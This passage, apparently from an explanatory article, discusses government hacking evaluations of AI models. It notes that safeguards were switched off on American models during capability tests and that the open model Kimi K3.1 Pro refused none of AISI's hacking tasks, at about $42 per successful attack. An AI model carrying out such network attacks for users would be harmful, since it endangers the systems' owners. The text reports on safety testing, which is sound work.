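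Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to which model is more useful to a malicious user. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards when it measured their abilities, which is the right way to find their limits, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it. An open model that scores lower may therefore already be more useful to someone who wants to attack a network.

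*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi in AISI's tests cost about $42 to run, so the expense will deter few criminals. But the testers built the networks, began inside them and knew how to set up the model. A criminal also has to choose a target, get in, avoid the police and collect the money. AISI warns that its July hacking results support no conclusions about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.
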